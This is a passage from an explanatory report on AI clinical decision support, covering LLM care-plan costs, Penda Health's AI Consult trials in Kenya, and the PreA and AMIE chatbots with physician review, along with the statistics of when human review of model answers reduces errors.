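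The models' plans cost an average of $314 per visit, 3.2 times the physicians' average of $97, according to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026). The models' figure covers 20 general models, whose averages ranged from $209 to $599. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) reports that plans from systems built for medicine cost no less. Diagnostic tests account for $105 of the $217 difference between the general models and the physicians, and extra referrals account for most of the rest.

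Physicians ordered no tests in two thirds of the visits. Depending on the model, the models added tests in 45% to 79% of those visits, often a standard set of blood tests. Telling the models to be careful with money narrowed the gap with physicians but did not close it.

Needless blood tests can also start a chain of further ones. One of the models' most common suggestions, a comprehensive metabolic panel, contains 14 measurements. Laboratories usually define the normal range so that about 5% of healthy people fall outside it on any one measurement. If the measurements were independent, a healthy patient's chance of at least one abnormal result would be

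1 − 0.95^14 = 51%

The measurements are partly related, so the true chance is lower, but a physician who orders the panel without a reason will often have to explain a meaningless result or repeat the test.

The physicians' plans are an imperfect standard. Nearly a fifth of the models' plans followed clinical guidelines and included something the physician had left out, so some of the extra money would buy better care. Physicians may also have ordered tests that they didn't record in the note. But they had seen the patients and could tell when someone looked well, which the models could not. The study didn't follow patients afterward, so it doesn't show which extra tests would have helped.

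A model's choices can also cost less than a physician's. Medical Economics describes a test of a Microsoft system that had to stay within a budget of $8,000 on 56 difficult cases. It reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, at 19.1% lower cost per case, although the physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Choosing each test within a budget is a different task from writing a plan on request. Listing everything raises a model's score on the treatment vignettes but adds to costs in a clinic.

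The physician can impose some of that discipline herself by asking, for each test the model suggests, which result would change what she does. For the tired 78-year-old, a blood count is clearly useful because a low result would start a search for bleeding. The models also tended to add a cholesterol test, but no result from it would explain two weeks of breathlessness.

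## Having the model check decisions during a visit

Software that checks every decision as a clinician records it can catch errors even when she would not have thought to ask for a second opinion. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built the best-studied example, AI Consult, into its electronic health record. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship and often have no specialist to call.

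### From a button to a traffic light

In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that they did so in 21.7% of 258,106 visits between February and October 2024, although use rose from 4% to 47% over the period. It warns that overconfident clinicians are prone to underuse tools that give advice only on request.

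*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the version Penda introduced in January 2025, which runs automatically. Each time the clinical officer fills in one of five parts of the record (the main complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on to another, the software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also sends instructions that summarise Kenyan guidelines and give examples of each level of alert. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

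| Colour | Meaning | What appears on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell, which the clinical officer can open or ignore |
| Red | Possible danger to the patient | A pop-up, which she must acknowledge before she continues |

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can change her decision, which triggers a new check, or leave it as it is.

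Even a yellow alert can lead to an important finding. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold, but the tool displayed a yellow box with a suggestion to check his heart because his heart rate was high. Njeri heard a murmur and referred him, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

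The model works only from what the clinician has typed. If Njeri had not recorded the heart rate, nothing in the notes would have prompted the software to suggest listening to the patient's heart.

### When to interrupt

Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinical officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Checking too early also caused problems, because the model flagged information as missing when the officer was about to enter it. Penda chose to run the check when the officer leaves a data-entry field. This still failed for clinicians who wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicines, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

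Choosing how serious a problem must be to turn the screen red is harder. Suppose 50 of 1,000 visits contain a dangerous error. Software that catches 45 of them but also flags 10% of the other 950 visits produces 140 alerts, of which 32% are real. A stricter threshold might catch 40 errors and flag 2% of the other visits. It would produce 59 alerts, of which 68% are real, but it would miss five more errors. The stricter threshold could still prevent more harm if clinicians stop reading alerts that are usually wrong, a problem known as alert fatigue.

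Penda made missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, a reason for a red alert, because later decisions depend on them. It relaxed the rule for incomplete histories, since the model was flagging histories for lacking detail that clinicians there don't normally record. Engineers also fixed a fault in which acknowledging one red alert triggered another check, and sometimes another red alert, while the clinician was still typing. The green tick was a late addition; without it, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

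Red alerts were still common at the start of the 2025 study, when 45% of visits had a red result on the first check of at least one part of the record. Njeri told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour, so a 45% rate would mean pop-ups in two or three visits an hour.

### Fewer errors on paper

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the new version. The software also ran silently for the others, so the researchers could see which alerts they would have received. Korom and colleagues give the total as 39,849 visits, though their two groups add up to 39,579. (Two digits seem to have changed places.)

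Physicians judged only a sample of 5,666 visits. The panel of 108, including 29 from Kenya, read each record without knowing whether the clinician had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main results cover visits from 1 March onwards:

relative reduction = 1 − (error rate with the tool / error rate without it)

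Diagnostic errors were 16% less frequent with the tool, and treatment errors were 13% less frequent. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. By the panel's standard, about half of the patients whose clinician had the tool still received faulty treatment. The panel found treatment errors even in a third of the visits that ended with a green result for treatment.

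The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, with chance-adjusted agreement of only 0.23 out of 1 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment. This is a weak reason to dismiss the result, because random disagreement tends to hide a real difference rather than create one. A more serious problem is that the panel saw only the notes, not the patients. The tool prompts clinicians to write more, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. By the end of the study, clinicians using the tool typically wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. The largest improvement, 32%, was in history-taking, where more complete notes would help most.

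OpenAI, which sells the model, funded the study, selected the physicians on the panel and employed seven of the 18 authors. Most of the other authors worked for Penda. Both companies had an interest in a favorable result, although the random assignment and blinded scoring limit how much that could have affected it.

Patients did not report a clear benefit. In calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the tool's group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered.

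### The randomised trial

A larger test of patients' outcomes began four days after that study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 52 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

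The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned care at a higher level, and harmful or unsafe events such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Researchers telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two physicians from a panel of six then reviewed each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

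The trial did not show that AI Consult prevents treatment failure. After exclusions, mainly of patients who had seen several clinical officers or could not be reached, treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the data are compatible with odds of failure from 45% lower to 8% higher with the tool.

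### How the adjusted result can reverse the raw one

The group without the tool did slightly better in the raw figures, with an odds ratio of about 1.08, but the group with the tool did better after adjustment, with a ratio of 0.77. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but a likely reason is that the split between the two groups differed widely by clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinical officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585.

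Two invented clinics show how this can change the total:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

In each clinic, patients do better with the tool (odds ratio about 0.75). But the tool looks worse overall because most patients treated with it attend the clinic where failures are common. Adjustment in effect compares patients within the same clinic.

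The trial's analysis also accounts for differences between clinical officers. One officer with many patients and an unusually high failure rate could shift the raw total for a whole group. The statistical model estimates a baseline for each officer, which reduces any one officer's influence on the results.

Adjusting for clinic and clinician is right when researchers randomise clinicians instead of patients. But the trial recorded only 196 failures, an average of 12 per clinic and about two per clinical officer, so the adjusted estimate is based on little data. Before adjustment, the group with the tool had eight more failures than the group without it. The 23% decrease in treatment failures that NPR reported is the adjusted odds ratio expressed as a percentage.

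The estimates for individual clinics favoured the tool in 14 of the 16. The method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them, so these are not 14 independent confirmations.

The trial may also have underestimated the tool's effect. Clinicians in both groups worked side by side and could exchange ideas. Some clinicians without AI Consult had probably used it until a few days earlier, in the 2025 study, and may have kept habits they learned from it.

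### Better plans, similar prescriptions

The panel also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. Most of the other outcomes barely differed:

| Outcome | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics for patients with a temperature of 38 °C or more | 76% | 79% |
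| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| Malnutrition diagnosed in the young children assessed | 38% | 36% |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Median patient satisfaction (1–5) | 4 | 4 |
| Median length of consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

These results are hard to reconcile. If treatment plans really improved, one might expect clinicians to have treated common conditions differently. The improvement may have been in conditions that the trial did not examine separately, and some of the groups were small. The record system also let clinical officers copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so part of the higher rating may reflect the model's writing rather than a change in care.

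Spending on antibiotics fell by an average of $0.15 per patient, while using the model cost $0.04. The researchers chose this comparison after the trial, and the $0.04 excludes the cost of building the software and training staff. Still, the model costs so little to use that its price is unlikely to decide whether a clinic adopts it.

### Why better decisions may not show in outcomes

In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, points out that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up without treatment. A child with a cold will usually recover whether or not the clinical officer prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic. Two weeks is also too short to show the benefit of treating high blood pressure, which may be preventing a stroke years later.

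Whether patients seek care elsewhere can be a misleading sign of how well they were treated. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they think they need.

The effect on treatment failures could be small. Suppose treatment fails for 20 of 1,000 patients, and clinicians' errors cause five of those failures. A tool that prevents 16% of the errors would then prevent fewer than one failure per 1,000 patients.

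The trial could reliably detect only a fall from 2% to 1%, or ten fewer failures per 1,000. If p1 and p2 are the failure rates without and with the tool, the number of patients a trial needs is roughly

2 × 7.85 × 1.5 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual significance level. The 1.5 is the trial's own allowance for patients of the same clinician tending to have similar results.

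| Failure rate falls from 2% to | Patients needed, before dropouts |
|---|---|
| 1.0% | about 7,000 |
| 1.5% | about 32,000 |
| 1.8% | about 219,000 |

The middle row is close to the trial's estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Confirming an effect of that size would have taken more than three times as many patients as the researchers enrolled.

Hospital admissions and deaths matter more than return visits but are rarer. PATH, the global health non-profit that sponsored the trial, hired two independent academics to calculate how many patients a trial would need to detect a modest difference in these events. Agweyu and colleagues report that the answer was more than 100,000, and co-author Bilal Mateen told NPR it was about 139,000. The researchers decided not to extend the trial. Because the trial was too small to detect such a difference, the similar rates of admission and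 death do not rule out rare, serious harms from the tool.

### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

There is another possible reason why outcomes did not improve, which is that clinical officers often did not follow the advice. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the software had shown a red alert. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them (92%), as neutral in 40 and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. It then judged whether the clinician's decision to follow the advice or not was clinically justified. The counts in the paper's diagram add up as follows:

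| Clinician followed the advice | Cases | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Not at all | 232 | 18 | 214 |
| All | 1,000 | 284 | 716 |

The panel therefore considered 71.6% of the responses unjustified, but in about two thirds of those cases the clinician did part of what the model suggested.

Partial compliance can take many forms, because one alert may contain several suggestions. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives an example from the earlier study. A clinician had diagnosed tonsillitis, but the blood count showed anaemia. The model suggested reconsidering the diagnosis, looking for a cause, considering iron tests and including the anaemia in the treatment plan. The clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses but did not change the list of tests. This corrected the most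 important omission, but a strict reviewer could still call the response incomplete.

The paper does not define "justified" beyond describing the judgement the panel had to make. The panel also could not know about reasons the clinician never wrote down, such as a patient being unable to afford a test. The same physicians judged both the advice and the clinician's response to it, so once they had rated the advice as sound, they may have found it hard to accept a reason for departing from it.

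Some alerts were also less useful than "safe and appropriate" suggests. Njeri says about half of the tool's recommendations help her and the rest are seldom wrong. In the 2025 survey, one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down.

These objections make the exact figure doubtful, but they probably don't explain all of it. The panel found that clinicians rejected the advice entirely in 232 cases and had good reason to in only 18 of them.

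### Neglect as a failure of oversight

Clinicians are supposed to separate good advice from bad, so neglecting good advice is also a failure of oversight, although concerns about human authorisation usually focus on clinicians approving bad advice. The 2024 vignette trial showed a similar pattern, in which physicians gained little from GPT-4 although it scored far higher alone.

For software that checks decisions, the benefit depends on three quantities:

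errors corrected = errors made × share the software flags × share of those the clinician corrects

If software flags 80 of 100 serious errors and clinicians correct one in five of those flagged, 16 errors get corrected. Software that flagged all 100 would raise the total only to 20, while persuading clinicians to correct two in five of the original 80 would raise it to 32. Penda could therefore gain more from improving how clinicians respond than from buying a better model, unless the better model's advice is also more convincing.

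The problem existed before the automatic version. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,469 records from mid-2024. The model's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of them, but clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. Some of those notes presumably needed no change. Clinicians also kept 67 harmful recommendations, so they were not simply too sceptical.

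During the first weeks of the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the software had produced several red alerts about checking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw the alerts, because the pop-ups did not yet appear reliably and the software did not record acknowledgements. Unless a hospital knows whether a clinician saw an alert, it can't tell a software fault from a clinician's decision.

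Penda found a way to get clinicians to ignore fewer alerts. It measured the share of visits that ended with a red result still in place. At first this was between 35% and 40%, whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. Managers then explained the tool, coached clinicians individually and told each one how they ranked among their colleagues. The share fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% for the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 12.7% in this period. In the first month it was 4.3%, which could have been due to chance.

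The randomised trial introduced no extra incentives to follow the advice, so its results show what happens when a clinic makes the tool available and leaves its use to the clinicians. A clinic that coaches its staff might see more benefit, but the trial can't show how much.

Ranking clinicians by their red alerts rewards them for clearing an alert, whether they treat the patient differently, add a sentence to the note, or accept advice they should have rejected. The panel considered about 4% of the red-alert advice unsafe or inappropriate, so a clinic that rewards following the advice will also get more of those errors. It would be safer to review a sample of the alerts that clinicians rejected, ask for their reasons, and coach only those whose reasons were poor. The review would also show which alerts Penda should remove.

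Health workers in two Nigerian clinics drafted a complete care plan for each patient before seeing the model's comments on it. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports that the workers then changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients. Clinicians will evidently act on a model's feedback in some settings, but the changes do not necessarily improve their prescribing.

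### Use that fades during a shift

Clinicians may also stop opening a tool when they are tired or busy. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, a decision-support system that combines several language models. Researchers followed 1,138 patients in two units of a hospital emergency department for four weeks. Physicians in only one of the units had the tool.

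Reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled answers clinically appropriate, but physicians' use of the tool fell from 68% of opportunities to 30% over the study. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

Each additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a physician would open the tool by 28%. The effect compounds:

odds after h hours = odds at the start × 0.72^h

If a physician opened the tool for two thirds of patients at the start of a shift, she would open it for about 35% after four hours and 13% after eight. Her use would therefore be lowest at the end of the shift, when she may most need help.

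Yesil attributes the pattern to fatigue, which is plausible, but crowding or an approaching handover could also produce it. The decline over four weeks may have a different cause, such as the novelty wearing off. The odds of physicians using the tool were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so they may have been saving it for cases where they expected it to help.

AI Consult avoids part of this problem because nobody has to open it. But a tired clinician can still dismiss an alert without reading it, and a count of alerts displayed would record that she used the tool. A clinic should track, for each hour of the shift, what clinicians change after an alert. If they change much less towards the end, the clinic could limit late alerts to the most dangerous errors, or have a pharmacist check late prescriptions before the patient leaves.

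## Approving a history and plan that the model has prepared

In Penda's clinics, the clinical officer questions the patient and the model comments on what the officer records. Some developers have reversed that order. Their model interviews the patient, writes up the history and proposes a diagnosis and plan, which a clinician then reads. In some versions the clinician also sees the patient after reading the model's work, while in others the clinician's approval is the only human step.

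### From deciding to reviewing

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research chatbot that takes medical histories. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe a version that may not give individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or recommendation tailored to the patient. It works like this:

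1. The model asks about the complaint, past illnesses, medicines and family history until it has a first list of possible diagnoses.
2. It asks further questions to tell those diagnoses apart.
3. It summarises the conversation and invites the patient to correct it.
4. It writes a note with the history, likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
5. A physician sees the transcript, note and message side by side. She can edit the note and message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

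During the interview, a separate software step checks each reply for medical advice and rewrites it if necessary before the patient sees it.

The physician starts her review after the questioning is over, so she can't choose each question in light of the last answer, as she would in an ordinary visit. The model also chose its later questions to distinguish between diagnoses already on its list, so the transcript contains plenty of evidence about those and little about others. A reviewer can therefore find that everything fits the proposed diagnosis because the interview didn't include questions that might have turned up contrary evidence.

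### The PreA trial

PreA is a chatbot that interviews patients on their phones shortly before they see a hospital specialist. Many patients in China go to a hospital without a referral, so the specialist starts with almost no information. PreA gives the specialist a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses, and suggested tests and treatment.

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested the chatbot, PreA, at two hospitals in western China. They randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone (691 in the analysis), use it with help from staff (689) or not use it (689). The 2,069 patients saw 111 specialists in 24 fields.

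| Average | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Patients' rating of ease of communication (1–5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Patients' satisfaction (1–5) | 3.99 | 3.41 |
| Specialists' rating of the report's help with coordinating care (1–5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |

Patients who used the PreA chatbot alone did about as well as those who had help from staff, so most people who could use it evidently didn't need help.

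Consultations were 76 seconds (28.7%) shorter with PreA. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each PreA report, 11 seconds more than they spent on the control group's, so the net saving was about 65 seconds. Patients spent three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so overall they had more time to describe their problem. This may be one reason they rated the visit more highly, although knowing which group they were in may also have affected their ratings.

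The specialists' ratings are less impressive than they look, because the control group's report contained only the patient's age and sex. Specialists in the trial saw 15% more patients per shift than matched colleagues outside it, but the researchers did not choose those specialists at random. The trial did not establish whether PreA led to more correct diagnoses or better recoveries.

### Did the specialists copy the chatbot?

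A specialist who receives a ready-made diagnosis might simply adopt it. To look for signs of this, Tao and colleagues took 876 clinical notes, 576 of them about patients who had used PreA, and trained software to tell the two kinds apart. They measured its success with a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of PreA patients' notes the software identified, FP the number of other notes it mistook for them, and FN the number of PreA patients' notes it missed. The software scored 0.57, the same as tossing a coin for each of the 876 notes, which would find 288 of the PreA patients' notes, miss 288 and mislabel 150 of the other 300. The two groups of notes also didn't differ detectably in the number of diagnoses, tests and treatments they contained.

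Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" that specialists did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. It is good evidence that they did not paste in its text, but the researchers had deliberately made copying difficult by having specialists read the report on the patient's phone. A product that puts its draft straight into the health record would remove that obstacle.

The test is much weaker evidence of whether specialists adopted the chatbot's judgement, because a specialist can accept a suggested diagnosis and record it in her usual few words. If PreA generally suggests the same illnesses that specialists diagnose anyway, the two sets of notes will look alike even if she has stopped thinking for herself. Many notes were also incomplete, and about a quarter to a third, depending on the section, had nothing to compare with PreA's report.

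Where a comparison was possible, the specialist's note agreed with the chatbot's report more than 90% of the time. That could mean both were right or that the specialist followed the chatbot. Of the 111 specialists, 63 found its diagnostic suggestions helpful for making decisions, so they presumably considered them. A better test would have the control patients use the chatbot too, hide those patients' reports from the specialists, and compare how often the diagnoses matched in each group.

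### AMIE under a physician's review

Unlike PreA's specialists, who met every patient, the reviewing physicians in the AMIE study met none. Actors played patients in 60 invented cases and typed their answers. Each case went to AMIE, to one of 20 physicians early in their careers, and to one of 20 nurse practitioners or physician assistants, who often work under a physician's supervision. AMIE and the clinicians all had to withhold medical advice and write a note, a plan and a draft message. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the results without knowing who had done the interview.

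| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed warning-sign questions asked | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Expected next steps included in the plan | 38.5% | 34.1% | 32.9% |
| Reviewer sent the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall result after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

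AMIE came first on most measures, but even its plans contained well under half of the expected steps. A model scored the diagnoses and next steps in the table. Independent physicians also preferred AMIE's plans overall, but found the nurse practitioners and physician assistants better at arranging follow-up and recognising when a patient needed more urgent care.

The comparison with clinicians is unfair because they had no training in this way of working, and physicians in particular are used to giving advice during a consultation. Stutz and Harris (2025) acknowledge in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that the study probably underestimates clinicians' abilities considerably. All of the study's authors work for Google.

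Reviewing an AMIE case took a physician about 40% less time than a full typed consultation had taken in an earlier study. The saving may be smaller compared with a spoken consultation. Reviewing AMIE's notes took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' notes, probably because AMIE's were longer. In interviews, reviewers described the editing as mentally demanding. They were trying to make one note suit the patient, other clinicians and the billing office.

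Reviewers' edits improved AMIE's list of diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Some of this difference may be chance, since a very good list has more room to get worse than to improve. Reviewers also corrected invented details and added advice on when to seek urgent care, which ratings of the diagnoses don't measure. Still, reviewers sent the message in 56 cases, while independent physicians considered the reviewer's decision fully appropriate in only 30. In most of the others, the physicians thought the reviewer should have edited the message differently.

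### AMIE with real patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried a newer version of AMIE with 100 adults at a Boston primary care clinic. The patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent appointment. This version did tell them about possible diagnoses, as topics to raise with their clinician. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it.

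No conversation had to be stopped, though with only 100 patients the true rate of such stops could be as high as about 3%, and the clinic had excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints. The supervising physician stepped in three times without ending the chat: once to ask more about a patient's symptoms and rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct the date of an operation. A physician reading the transcript the next day would have had to contact the patient to ask the extra questions about symptoms.

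AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and ranked it first for 55. For about half of the patients, clinicians made the final diagnosis without a confirming test. They received AMIE's list beforehand, so it may have influenced the diagnoses that researchers used to assess it. But the list was also usually right when a test confirmed the diagnosis. Independent physicians rated AMIE's plans about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective.

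Clinicians said in interviews that their visits had shifted from gathering information to verifying it, and compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student. But in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they reported having had no chance to read the transcript or summary before the visit. This was partly because staff had to email the documents. The patient was still safe, because the clinician could ask the questions again.

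The study had no comparison group. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced a larger trial with Included Health, an American healthcare provider, to compare Google's system with standard care. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes that trial as ongoing.

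### What a reviewer can miss

A reviewer who never meets the patient can catch some errors reliably and has almost no chance of catching others:

| Problem | Can the reviewer find it? |
|---|---|
| The note contradicts the transcript | Yes, if she reads both |
| The plan doesn't fit the facts in the note | Yes |
| The patient forgot an illness or a medicine | Only if she checks the health record |
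| Nobody asked an important question | Only if she thinks of the question herself |
| The patient looks pale, hesitates or winces | No |

In one AMIE case, the note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then cited the absence of that pain as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder. A reviewer could correct this error by reading the transcript, but the transcript won't include symptoms the patient never mentioned. Real patients mention less than actors with a script, and *SymptomAI*, a Google Research study of chatbot interviews with 13,917 people, notes that they often give incomplete information.

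Suppose the invented 78-year-old tells a chatbot that her shoulders have been stiff and painful every morning for three weeks. The chatbot asks about injuries, fever, weakness and her medicines. It then writes a note proposing polymyalgia rheumatica, an inflammatory condition common at her age. The plan is a blood test, acetaminophen and an appointment in two weeks.

The note matches the transcript, the diagnosis fits the symptoms and the plan looks sensible, but nobody asked whether she had headaches, jaw pain when chewing or trouble with her eyesight. She has had all three for several days and assumes they are unrelated to her shoulders. Together they suggest giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that often accompanies polymyalgia and can cause permanent blindness, so she needs treatment today.

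However carefully the physician read the transcript, she would have to think of giant cell arteritis herself to notice that the questions about it were missing. She has a better chance if she first looks only at the patient's age and complaint, lists the dangerous illnesses she would want to rule out, and then searches the transcript for a question about each. A note that distinguished "the patient has no headache" from "nobody asked about headaches" would also help. AMIE's software writes "N/A" under an empty heading, but its headings, such as "history of present illness", are so broad that one missing question would not leave a heading empty.

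The clinician can't rely on the model's confidence either. In Boston, AMIE's confidence rose as the conversation went on, whether or not its final list of diagnoses was right.

A clinician who notices a gap in the history needs a way to ask the patient about it. AMIE's reviewers could only send the message or request a follow-up consultation, and they asked for more options, such as phoning the patient, ordering tests or calling an ambulance.

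### Better access or a rubber stamp?

Clinicians also miss questions. The early-career physicians in the AMIE study asked fewer of the warning-sign questions than the chatbot did, and a specialist with four minutes per patient can't ask many. For patients who would otherwise wait weeks or see nobody, a thorough interview by a chatbot and a brief review by a physician may well be an improvement. The chatbot can also interview patients at any hour, and the physician can review the cases when she has time.

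Some clinics already work in a similar way. Akido, an American company, sends a medical assistant or community health worker to meet the patient and ask the questions its software suggests. The assistant can at least see whether the patient is pale or short of breath. A licensed clinician then reviews every recommendation and can oversee a whole team of assistants, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Akido Labs, partners launch AI-powered street medicine program in Bay Area*. Pennic (2026) reports in *Akido Unveils First AI-Native Health System Powered by ScopeAI* that in July 2026 Akido said it was extending the software across 100 clinics and other services with a million patients.

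Web Summit's *Solving humanity's healthcare crisis means turning to AI* credits Akido's system with letting a doctor handle four times as many patients a day. If the working day stays the same length, each patient gets a quarter of the doctor's time. That may be enough for a good review, since the doctor no longer does the interview. But the system saves time only if most reviews are short and few patients need to be called back. A reviewer with a long queue therefore has a reason to send the message instead of asking another question. AMIE's reviewers sent 56 of 60 messages even without such a queue.

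The case for the arrangement is much stronger when the clinician then sees the patient. It was reasonable for PreA's specialists to spend only 15 seconds on a report because they then spent three minutes with the patient. If no clinician were going to see the patient, a 15-second review would be a formality.

A clinic that wants to approve plans remotely should start with complaints that rarely turn out to be emergencies, much as Utah started with renewals of existing prescriptions. It should also set aside time for reviewers to call patients and record how often they do. If reviewers call a smaller share of patients as cases increase, while the mix of patients and the software stay the same, they have probably stopped checking for questions the model failed to ask.

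## Designing the approval step so that it catches errors

When physicians edited the lists of diagnoses that Google's AMIE chatbot had proposed, they improved four and made 13 worse. An approval step therefore has to stop the model's errors without spoiling its correct answers. A hospital that counts only the errors its clinicians catch won't see how often they make correct answers worse.

### When review helps and when it harms

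Let e be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the clinician catches, and o the share of correct answers that she wrongly overturns. If she puts right every error she catches, then

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

The first term covers the errors she misses, and the second covers the ones she introduces. Suppose she catches 65% of errors and overturns 5% of correct answers. The table shows the results for 2,000 answers from models of different quality.

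| Model's error rate | Wrong before review | Errors caught | Correct answers overturned | Wrong after review | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 130 | 90 | 160 | 8.0% |
| 5% | 100 | 65 | 95 | 130 | 6.5% |
| 2% | 40 | 26 | 98 | 112 | 5.6% |

The clinician works equally well in all three rows, but she improves only the weakest model's results. Review breaks even when the final error rate equals the model's own, which happens at

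e = o / (c + o) = 0.05 / 0.70 = 7.1%

With an accurate model, avoiding changes to correct answers matters more than catching extra errors. At an error rate of 5% there are 19 correct answers for every wrong one, so lowering the share of correct answers the clinician overturns by one percentage point prevents as many errors as raising the share of errors she catches by 19 points. The break-even error rate would fall only to 5.3% if she caught 90% of errors instead of 65%, but to 1.5% if she overturned 1% of correct answers instead of 5%.

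Real clinicians can do worse than these invented figures. The counts from the CORA experiment in dermatology imply that physicians ended up right in 33.7% of the cases where the model was wrong, and wrong in 10.4% of the cases where it was right. At those rates, physician review reduces errors only if the model is wrong more than about 24% of the time, and CORA was wrong only 12.5% of the time.

The formula gives all errors equal weight. With the 5% model, review removes 65 errors and adds 95. If the 65 include several cases of undetected bleeding and the 95 are mostly unnecessary blood counts, patients are better off even though the error rate rose. The formula also leaves out facts that only the clinician has. It assumes that c and o stay the same when the model changes, but a clinician who hasn't seen an error for weeks may well check less carefully.

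### Errors that trained physicians missed

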